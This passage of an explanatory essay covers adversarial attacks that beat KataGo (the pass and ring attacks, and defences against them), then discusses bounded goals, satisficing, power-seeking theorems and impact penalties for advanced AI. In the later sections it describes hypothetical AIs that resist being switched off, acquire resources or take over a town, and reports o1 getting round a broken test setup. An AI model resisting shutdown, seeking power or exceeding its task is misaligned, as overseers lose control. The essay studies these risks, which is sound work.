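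At the reported error rate, a hundred unnecessary moves would carry a total risk of about 0.3%. This estimate doesn't include the danger of reaching the fifty-move limit, and the real risk could be lower in a simple rook ending or much higher in a complicated position.

Some of the mistakes come from errors in the network's value estimates. In one position, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. Two king moves win, and the network valued the resulting positions at 0.85 and 0.39. It valued the position after a third king move, which only draws, at 0.91. The search preferred the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

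In another position, the network alone ranked the winning pawn move highest, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search had spread an error in the network's values, and overcoming that error took about 2,700 simulations. In the positions that Haque and colleagues examined closely, a deep enough search always found the right move.

Leela may not be equally reliable with more pieces on the board. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller also tested a 1% sample of positions from six kinds of five-piece endgame. They set both programs to the same strength and mostly tested them without search. Leela chose a move that spoiled the win in 0.8% of winning positions with a queen against a pawn, and in 1.1% when White also had a rook, even though the extra rook put White much further ahead. Stockfish's error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.3%.

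Saturation could explain the rise in Leela's error rate, since almost every move looks winning when White has so much extra material. Another possible cause is lack of training, since such one-sided positions may be rare in training games. Haque and colleagues found that, in at least one kind of endgame, the network made more mistakes at distances from mate with fewer positions. Sadmine and colleagues found that a search of 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four-piece endgames where they tried it, but they did not test search in the ending with queen and rook.

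A user in the forum thread *Endgame analysis* complained that Leela can throw away the win when it has many ways to win. The raw network does make such mistakes. With search, they are much rarer than one might expect from Leela's reputation for trolling, at least when only three or four pieces remain.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during play. But late in a game, stones that are certain to survive may divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. A solver can search each area completely and then combine the results to find the best move on the whole board. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves.

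Husna and Müller started with 22 difficult endgame puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake by White loses the game. To suit the solver, they used a second version of each puzzle with clearer boundaries between the areas. They also created easier positions by playing out nine of the puzzles perfectly and simplifying a tenth, which was very large. Black, the losing side, moves first in some of these easier positions.

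The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a move that kept the best possible score. A search of 100 visits covers roughly 100 positions.

| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

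Most of the puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while the easier positions often have four to ten. KataGo can therefore play less accurately in the easier positions and still pick a winning move.

In most of the easier positions, the solver could also identify the move that gained the most in its own part of the board. In 345 positions from the simplified puzzle, KataGo's moves with 100 visits always kept the best possible final score, but only 73.8% of them were also the best local moves. The rest could be slightly worse locally without changing the final score because local moves can differ in value by a fraction of a point, while the final score changes only in whole points.

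In the same comparison for 125 positions from the perfect games, KataGo missed the best local move in about 19 positions on average, and in three of those it also lost part of the final score. Across both sets, only about 3% of its roughly 109 locally inferior moves affected the score. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and doesn't learn the small differences between moves.

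In the original puzzles, KataGo chose wrongly about a quarter of the time with 100 visits, and more search did not reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, and the strong network's results improved at first and then got worse. Chance may explain part of the decline, because results varied between runs and each of the 22 puzzles accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the success rate. But more search also failed to help reliably on individual puzzles.

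In one solved Go endgame, the only winning move is at K1, but KataGo never settled on it. After 25,600 visits, it was spending almost all of its search on a losing move at F11, to which the network had initially given a low probability. KataGo's win rate for every move stayed below 0.4, although White's position was won. In a larger puzzle, KataGo began choosing a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search went deeper, and all the losing moves kept high win rates. In both puzzles, KataGo failed to separate winning moves from losing ones.

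These errors are systematic. Some of the puzzles contain long corridors of empty points, and the order in which players fill them matters. According to Husna and Müller, the errors occur because the network has not learned the correct relative values of these moves and often plays a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play complete endgames against the solver. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, reports that KataGo won all 333 games that began from the simplified puzzle but only 109 of the 120 that began from positions in the perfect games. KataGo used 100 visits per move according to the thesis, but 500 according to the paper. The 120 starting positions came from nine puzzles, so the 11 losses may reflect a few repeated errors. In one of the other games, KataGo was already losing as Black and gave up an extra point without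 changing the winner.

These positions show what can happen after a program has let a large lead shrink to half a point. None of them involves a large lead, so they do not show how KataGo plays when it is far ahead. In one of Husna's examples, the solver won by half a point as White, then switched colours and won by half a point as Black. With one extra point, KataGo would have won the second game.

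## Adversarial tests: programs that were wrongly sure of winning

In the solved endgames, KataGo's mistakes usually lost about a point, so with a slightly bigger lead it would still have won. But it can make far larger mistakes. Researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo by steering it into positions where it estimates its win rate at above 0.99 just before it loses a huge group.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

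KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) instead trained a new network, the attacker, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the attacker's own moves as training data, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker could not see inside KataGo's network, but it could feed in any position and read the output. In its tree search, it searched its own moves in the usual way and sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. It could therefore plan for the replies KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones, whereas an ordinary program would have planned for good replies.

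An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weaker version and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

### The early pass

The first successful attack, described on the project's web page *Pass attack*, used the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker takes one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes before doing so. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the attacker scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for areas that still contain enemy stones.

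The attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. In that setting, KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues looked at KataGo's estimates in 250 of these games. After its last move in each one, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only three of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86, an error of about 220 points.

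Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win, so one could object that it lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they used rules on which KataGo had trained and switched off its options for human-style play. The positions could also be judged accurately, since the attacker's own network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% when the true figure was 98.8%.

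When KataGo passed, its network was already counting the areas containing the uncaptured stones as its own, so capturing them would have added little or nothing to its expected margin. A program that maximised only points would have had the same reason to pass, so the pass doesn't show that KataGo was indifferent to margin once it had enough points.

A little search mostly stopped this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker still won 88% of games, provided the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly, but it won only 8% at 16 visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves, and the attacker then lost every game.

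### The ring attack

A new attacker, trained with that rule in place, found a weakness that search does not remove. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, because KataGo defends too late. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker, which used 600 visits per move, got these results against KataGo without the passing rule:

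| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked as a beginner on a public server and lost to a novice on the research team.

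More search helps to some extent. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the fully trained attacker set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after the last chance to escape, compared with about six in the games with less search. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

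KataGo's developer suggested a cause in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A network could judge how close a group is to capture by using a simple method that passes information from stone to stone to count the empty points next to the group. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. If the group formed a ring, the same information could travel all the way round and be counted again, making the group look safer than it is. He was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

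### KataGo's win rate in a lost game

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows KataGo's win rate through one game. KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move, and the attacker captured its ring at move 273.

| Move | KataGo's win rate |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

KataGo rated its chance of winning at 99% five moves before the capture, but it lost by 140.5 points. The swings in its estimate suggest that its search detected the danger at some moments and missed it at others. Wang and colleagues found, however, that KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed without such warning, often just one move before the capture.

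Pelrine's commentary on a different game shows how simple the missed defence can be. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits, had a win rate above 90% by move 9. The attacker began its small group at move 20 and, starting at move 74, took more than a hundred moves to surround the ring. As late as move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

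### The risk that a win rate leaves out

A program that reports a win rate of 0.99 may be right about most of the board and wrong about one group. Suppose that in a fraction *r* of games the program has overlooked something fatal, and that its win rate *p* is accurate in the rest. Its true chance of losing is

$$r + (1-r)(1-p)$$

If *r* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.99, the program loses about 6% of the time. If it plays more cautiously and raises *p* to 0.999, its own estimate of the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the true risk falls only from about 6% to 5.1%. The same caution would barely help against the ring attack, where *r* is close to 1. A cautious program spends its extra moves on groups it rates as in danger, and KataGo rated the ring as safe.

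KataGo's win rates could still be accurate on average. If one ordinary game in 10,000 contained a fatal ring, the error would change the average result by only 0.0001. The attacker, however, creates a ring in nearly every game. The optimiser's curse can occur without an opponent, but here the opponent was actively looking for errors. Spight's suggestion of checking win rates against professional game records would probably have missed the problem, because such rings are rare in human play.

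Results against ordinary opponents may therefore be a poor guide to how a program will do against an opponent trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, though this result comes from a single training run per agent.

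### Spare points as a buffer

Some of the games against KataGo support Jasiek's advice to keep extra points in reserve against misjudgements. *Positional adversarial training*, a third page from the project, describes a later attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which brings a dead enemy group back to life. In one game KataGo's win rate had reached 98% by move 24. It made this mistake at move 344 and still seemed to be ahead, but it made the mistake again at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points. A lead 11 points larger might have covered both mistakes.

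Pelrine learned to carry out this attack by hand against KataGo without search. Some of his attempts failed because he was too far behind to win even after KataGo made the mistake. He had to keep the score fairly close while he set the trap.

The buffer would have to be very large to protect against the ring attack. *Game analysis* lists the scores of 21 games KataGo lost, which the team studied to see the effect of search. KataGo lost the closest by 27.5 points and the median game by 97.5. These margins only roughly indicate what the ring was worth, because play continued after the capture. But they are far larger than the few points AlphaGo gave away in its endgames, or the roughly ten SAI gained on a small board by playing for a larger margin.

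In one game on a public server, Pelrine also beat a KataGo program after giving it nine handicap stones, worth well over 100 points. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's reward for points did not protect it from the ring attack. Pelrine used the attack to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, which ignores the margin, with each program using 100,000 visits per move.

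KataGo's large lead can itself help the attacker. The attacker concedes most of the centre while it builds the ring. Pelrine thinks this probably helps the attacker later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of the attacker's moves unanswered.

Unnecessary defence may protect a program better than spare points. Partway through training, the attacker was beating KataGo's strongest network but starting to lose more often to a much earlier one. Neither network used search. Pelrine noticed that when the early network was far ahead, it made many defensive moves, even when they weren't needed and other moves would have gained more points. Some of these defensive moves happened to save the group under attack. He compared this to beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is necessary.

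This explanation is a hypothesis based on a small sample of games, and the early network still lost some of them. If it is right, moves that looked slack made the program safer because they did not depend on its judgement of where the danger was. Rewarding margin more strongly would discourage such moves, since they lose points.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 6% of games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

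Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. First, they repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Second, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

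They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often some of the ring attackers won, including one result from *Positional adversarial training*:

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
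| After nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attacker had little success once KataGo searched more deeply. But every defended program still lost many games to some version of the ring attack. Humans find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo's networks did not learn a defence that worked reliably across them.

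The transformer's losses count against convolutional networks being the main cause, but they fit the other half of the developer's explanation, that rings are too rare in training. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays its equal may never face an opponent that exploits rings.

They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The difficulty is finding that variety. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. They also suggest that developers keep updating the program while the attacker is still learning.

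### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training website lists more than 95 million training games and added a very strong, larger network in April 2026, and KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, though AI Sensei sells analysis based on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to May 2024, so their results do not show how well the newer ones resist a freshly trained attacker. Their own transformer result suggests that changing the design alone will not be enough to resist one.

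Strong human players can now beat KataGo with a moderate handicap and no obvious trick. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead with a win rate of 99%, and won by 11.5 points after a contest over territory without fierce fighting. Losing one game in three would be surprising if 99% had been Shin's real chance. A program's win rate need not apply to a human who has to defend the lead against a stronger player.

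### How far the results reach

Unlike ordinary opponents, the attackers trained for a long time against a program that never changed, and they could look up its likely replies. Their skills were also quite specific to the program they trained against. Without further training, the ring attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After its extra training against the May 2023 version of KataGo, its win rate against the original version fell from 97% to 56%.

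People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's 99% may therefore be a reasonable estimate in a normal game, but not against an opponent who knows about the weakness. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the public server without computer help. Other players have since used the ring attack against several Go programs, including SAI.

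## Bounded objectives and satisficing: would near-certain success make an AI stop?

KataGo lost to the ring attack because it estimated that it was almost certain to win and left a threatened group undefended. Much of the writing on advanced AI is about the opposite fault, in which a system that has almost certainly finished its task keeps working to remove any remaining doubt. Both faults can occur in a system whose objective has a maximum value.

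### The case for a goal with a ceiling

A bounded objective is a goal whose value cannot rise above a fixed maximum. Suppose one AI scores 1 point if it has made at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, while another scores 1 point for every paperclip. The second AI can always score more by building another factory. Once the first has made ten paperclips and puts its probability of success at 0.999999, nothing it does can add more than 0.000001 to its expected score.

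The ceiling also makes large gambles unattractive. Suppose each AI has ten paperclips and could try to take over a steelworks. The attempt has a one in ten chance of leaving the AI with a thousand paperclips, and otherwise the AI loses the ten it has. The AI that counts paperclips expects 100 from trying and 10 from not trying, so it tries. For the bounded AI, trying would cut the probability of success from 0.999999 to 0.1.

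A bounded AI gains from a drastic plan only if the plan adds less risk of failure than it removes. If the AI's probability of success is already 0.999999, the plan would have to fail less than once in a million attempts, and human resistance alone would usually make it riskier than that. This protection weakens if the AI can make extremely reliable plans or if the existing risk is larger. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will melt down the paperclips before the task is over, a plan to keep people away from them can be worthwhile even if its own risk of failure is almost that high.

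*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions other preferences that might make an AI less inclined to build up resources, including risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. But people who dislike risk buy insurance as well as turning down gambles, and the equivalent of insurance for an AI that has probably succeeded already is checking, guarding and repairing.

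### One more recount

Bostrom objects that an AI with a bounded goal still has reason to seek this kind of insurance. As *Superintelligence 12* summarises the argument, an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing, because it may have miscounted or its sensors or memory may be faulty. It has no other use for resources, so it could turn most of what it can reach into equipment for checking the count.

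*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) gives a more familiar example. In a talk at Google inspired by an earlier one of Yudkowsky's, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom won't stop. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, and the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. The broom gets nothing extra for each pail of water, so the goal is bounded. But if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

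Soares blames two features of the program. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, and the program makes the expected score as high as it can. A broom that could foresee that Mickey might switch it off would also have a reason to prevent that, because it cannot top up the cauldron while off.

A recount of the paperclips shows how small the gains are. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the AI has made fewer than ten, and a recount catches nine out of ten such mistakes in time for the AI to make up the shortfall. The recount raises the probability of success from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, a gain of 0.0000009. If it costs less than that on the scale of the AI's own goal, it is worth doing. A second recount gains 0.00000009, and recount number *k* gains

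$$0.9\times10^{-6}\times0.1^{\,k-1}$$

All the recounts the AI could make would together raise its probability of success by only 0.000001, but if recounting has no downside, each recount still adds a little to that probability.

The gains from recounting shrink so fast that even a tiny penalty for each recount would make the AI stop. If each one lowered its score by one trillionth, the sixth would still be worthwhile but the seventh would not. However, a downside affects the decision only if the goal includes it. The AI in Bostrom's example is scored only on paperclips, so the electricity bill its owners pay does not affect its decision.

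Repeating the same check also stops helping if every check has the same flaw. Suppose a tenth of the original doubt comes from the possibility that the camera misreads every count in the same way. Recounting with that camera can't bring the chance of a mistake below one in ten million, just as more search doesn't correct a value network that misjudges the same group in every position. To reduce the chance further, the AI would need a second camera, or another computer to check its reasoning, so even a goal of making ten paperclips could lead it to acquire equipment.

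Limited numerical precision wouldn't reliably stop an AI from recounting. In 32-bit arithmetic 0.99999999 rounds to 1, so an AI that stored its probability of success this way would calculate no benefit from a third recount. If it stored the probability of failure instead, it could calculate a benefit from about thirty more, because the same format represents numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1.

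An AI that expects no benefit from another recount may not stop either. If recounting, resting and taking some unrelated action all have the same score, its goal gives it no reason to prefer resting. Leela Chess Zero was in a similar situation when almost every move would have preserved its win, and it kept making aimless moves and gave away a knight.

### Why games hide the problem

The rules of board games give a program little opportunity for endless checking. When a game of Go is over, nothing the program does can change the result. Until then, it makes one move per turn, and each move only changes the position. The program cannot buy a faster computer or physically stop its opponent from playing, so it can make a win safer only through its moves, and once the position is settled, no move can make the win any safer. People also decide how long the program searches. KataGo searches less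 when it is clearly winning because a programmer wrote that into its example settings.

Go also allows complete certainty, because a search that follows every line of play to the end leaves no doubt about the result. A perfectly accurate program would therefore have no reason to prefer winning by more points. An AI acting in the world can never follow every possibility to the end, so a small doubt would remain even with better estimates. Those estimates would also show more clearly which precautions reduce that doubt, so greater accuracy could make the AI less likely to stop taking precautions.

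KataGo's early pass is the closest example in the Go evidence to skipping a recount, because capturing the attacker's stones would have removed all doubt. KataGo passed because its estimates did not reflect the value of the extra moves, although the pass looks like the behaviour of a system that stops because it is nearly certain of success. A little more search mostly prevented the mistake without any change to KataGo's goal.

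### Good enough

If maximising causes the trouble, one remedy is to build an AI that doesn't maximise. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He was describing people and other organisms, which have limited information and ability to calculate. A satisficing AI, or satisficer, accepts any action that it expects to reach a set threshold.

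A threshold can apply to outcomes or to probability, and the choice affects whether the AI stops. "At least ten paperclips" is a threshold on outcomes, and an AI that maximises its probability of meeting it keeps recounting the paperclips. Go programs such as AlphaGo already have this kind of threshold, because all wins count equally. "Any plan with at least a 99% chance of making ten paperclips" is a threshold on probability. An AI that is 99.9% sure it has succeeded has already met it, so it gains nothing from a recount that raises the figure to 99.99%.

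The designers have to choose the satisficer's threshold, and for a difficult task they may not know beforehand what level is achievable. If the threshold is too low, the AI may do the job badly. With a threshold of 0.99999999, perhaps only the plan that fills a warehouse with counting equipment qualifies, and the satisficer then behaves like a maximiser.

A threshold on probability can also fail if the AI applies it one step at a time, much as a Go program chooses one move at a time. Suppose a task takes 100 steps. The AI can do each step carefully, with no risk, or carelessly, with a 0.9% chance of ruining the whole task. At every step, being careless now and careful from then on gives a 99.1% chance of success, which passes a 99% threshold. An AI that is careless every time therefore always passes the threshold, yet it will complete the task only about 40% of the time. To avoid this, it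 must choose a whole plan at the start or keep track of the risks it has already taken.

The main weakness of satisficing is that the threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose. Making ten paperclips at a workbench is acceptable, but so is doing that and then taking over the town to guard them. The satisficer's behaviour depends on the order in which it searches if it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, or on how many plans of each kind are on its list if it picks at random.

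Some people use "satisficer" for an agent that maximises until it meets its target and then stops. Its designers would still have to specify what stopping means. Soares describes a similar difficulty with a button that suspends the broom. The broom could meet the technical definition of being suspended while another program it had started kept filling the cauldron.

Yudkowsky raises a related problem in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024). A satisficer could reach its threshold by building a maximiser, and for a very lazy AI this might even take the least effort. Yudkowsky concludes that satisficing is not "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer need not remain one if it can rewrite itself or build a successor. His argument shows only that building a maximiser would be acceptable to a satisficer. How likely the satisficer is to choose that plan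 depends again on how it picks among acceptable plans.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem that applies to satisficers that choose at random among the acceptable options. Their simplest example uses Pac-Man, who can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

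| Value of death | Number of assignments | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |

The maximiser stays alive under four of the six assignments. The satisficer is certain to survive under two and has an even chance under the other four, so no assignment makes it more likely to die than to live.

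The theorem extends this counting argument to larger sets of outcomes. Let *A* and *B* be two such sets. Suppose that whenever a goal makes the agent more likely to choose from *A*, there are *n* ways to rearrange the values that make it more likely to choose from *B*. Suppose also that no rearranged goal comes up twice in this process. Then, among all the rearrangements of any starting goal,

$$\text{number favouring } B \;\geq\; n\times\text{number favouring } A$$

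In the proof, each goal that favours *A* comes with its own *n* goals that favour *B*. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule with this property retargetable. Satisficing is retargetable if the agent has finitely many options and *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, meaning *n* sets of options that each match *A* after certain outcomes are swapped. These swaps must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2, because there is one outcome in which Pac-Man dies and two in which he survives.

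In their terminology, an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well on a wide range of goals. The agent can usually reach more outcomes from such states. If staying on allowed a thousand copies of the outcomes available after shutdown, at least a thousand times as many rearranged goals would favour staying on as would favour shutdown.

The result also covers agents that always choose the best option, agents that always choose the worst, and any other rule that depends only on the options' expected values. Averaged over the six assignments in the table, the maximiser and the satisficer both survive two thirds of the time, and so does an agent that ignores the values and picks at random. The tendency towards power therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and a designer cannot remove it just by making the agent try less hard.

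The theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, although people do not choose an AI's goals by shuffling values at random. Most rearrangements of "fill the cauldron" are goals that nobody would want, and the theorem does not show whether the original goal is among the exceptions it allows. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, challenges the broader idea that power is useful for so many goals that we should expect AI systems to seek it. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build such systems. They also do not yet see how to apply the theorem to some settings with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

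Their result for satisficing also assumes a random choice. It doesn't cover a satisficer that considers simple, ordinary plans first and takes the first one that is good enough, because its choice depends on more than the plans' expected values. If most acceptable plans involve acquiring power, a random choice will probably be one of them, so a safer rule has to favour ordinary plans in some way, as quantilisers do.

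The agent's abilities matter too. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores well can reach far more outcomes outside the room than inside it, so Turner and Tadepalli argue that most rewards based on what is on the screen at the end would lead it to leave. They speculate that learning algorithms will become easier to redirect as they improve, which would strengthen this tendency.

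### Costs and deadlines

Another way to stop the recounts is to keep the maximiser but charge it for effort. Suppose its score is its probability of success *p*, minus a price *λ* for each kilowatt-hour of energy it uses. The most it will spend on removing the remaining doubt is

$$\frac{1-p}{\lambda}$$

kilowatt-hours. If *p* is 0.999 and *λ* is one billionth, this comes to a million kilowatt-hours, a great deal of energy for a cauldron. Raising the price a thousandfold lowers the limit to a thousand. But at that price the AI would also accept a success rate ten percentage points lower to save 100,000 kilowatt-hours, which might be a bad bargain on an important task. Kolobov and colleagues had the same difficulty with their penalty for failure, because nothing in the problem determines the right exchange rate.

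The charge must also cover everything the AI sets in motion, or it could save energy by having other machines do the work. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one participant proposed an energy cap that would somehow include all activity under the AI's control. Another suggested limiting the AI's computing time, its energy, the area it may touch and the certainty it aims for, such as 89 to 95%. The second participant added that Bostrom had examined very similar ideas and still thought the AI would be extremely hard to constrain.

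Once a goal's deadline has passed, more checking can't improve the chance of success. If the goal is for the cauldron to be full at noon, nothing the broom does at one o'clock can affect whether it succeeds. "As soon as possible" doesn't set such a deadline. A robot told to fetch milk as soon as possible would fetch it promptly, but it might then keep checking that it had brought the right bottle, because it could still correct a mistake.

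The deadline must apply to the state of the cauldron rather than to the broom's confidence. A broom rewarded for being sure that the cauldron was full at noon could keep investigating for years. Even with a well-written deadline, all actions after noon score the same, so the designers need to specify separately that the broom should then do nothing. Before noon, the deadline limits only the broom's time, and a more capable broom can do more in that time.

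If a task repeats, such as making ten paperclips every year, an AI has a reason not to wreck the town while checking this year's batch, because doing so could endanger next year's. It has the same reason to make sure nobody switches it off in the meantime.

### Low impact as a secondary objective

Designers can also penalise an AI for its effects on the rest of the world. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops a method called attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main task. The agent does not pursue the auxiliary goals, but it loses points if it changes how well it could pursue them. In outline, the score for taking action *a* in state *s* is

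$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where *R* is the reward for the main task, *k* is the number of auxiliary goals, *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. The bars make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent also pays for acquiring power.

Turner's example is a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward. They can correct the reward later, but they cannot undo the damage if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. In small grid worlds, the penalty made agents more careful even when Turner generated the auxiliary goals at random. It also worked, without making the agents worse at their main task, in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Turner does not claim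 that the method reliably prevents an AI from seeking power.

A penalty of this kind has the most influence when success is almost certain. Suppose diverting a river into the cauldron would raise the broom's probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 and change its abilities on the auxiliary goals by 0.2 on average. With *λ* at 0.01, the penalty is 0.002 and the gain is only 0.0009, so the broom leaves the river alone. If the cauldron had only an even chance of being full, diverting the river could raise that probability by almost 0.5, and the same penalty would not prevent it.

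KataGo's reward for points also has the most influence when the program is far ahead. The penalty for impact likewise has to be part of the score, because if low impact only broke exact ties, the broom would divert the river for any gain, however small.

Soares distinguishes having a low impact from not trying too hard and from avoiding absurd strategies. A broom that minimised its impact could still spend a century inspecting the cauldron, as long as it disturbed nothing else.

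### Would a far stronger AI leave anything for people?

In the essay MIRI published, Yudkowsky replies to the claim that superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave us that share to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to.

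The comparison matters only if the AI would otherwise take all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. He describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured service, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret text. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to persist like this, and that a company would replace an AI that made less effort with a more profitable one. He also points to the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. He writes that one could imagine a version that gave away a pawn or two when it was sure of winning, "but it's not simpler to build".

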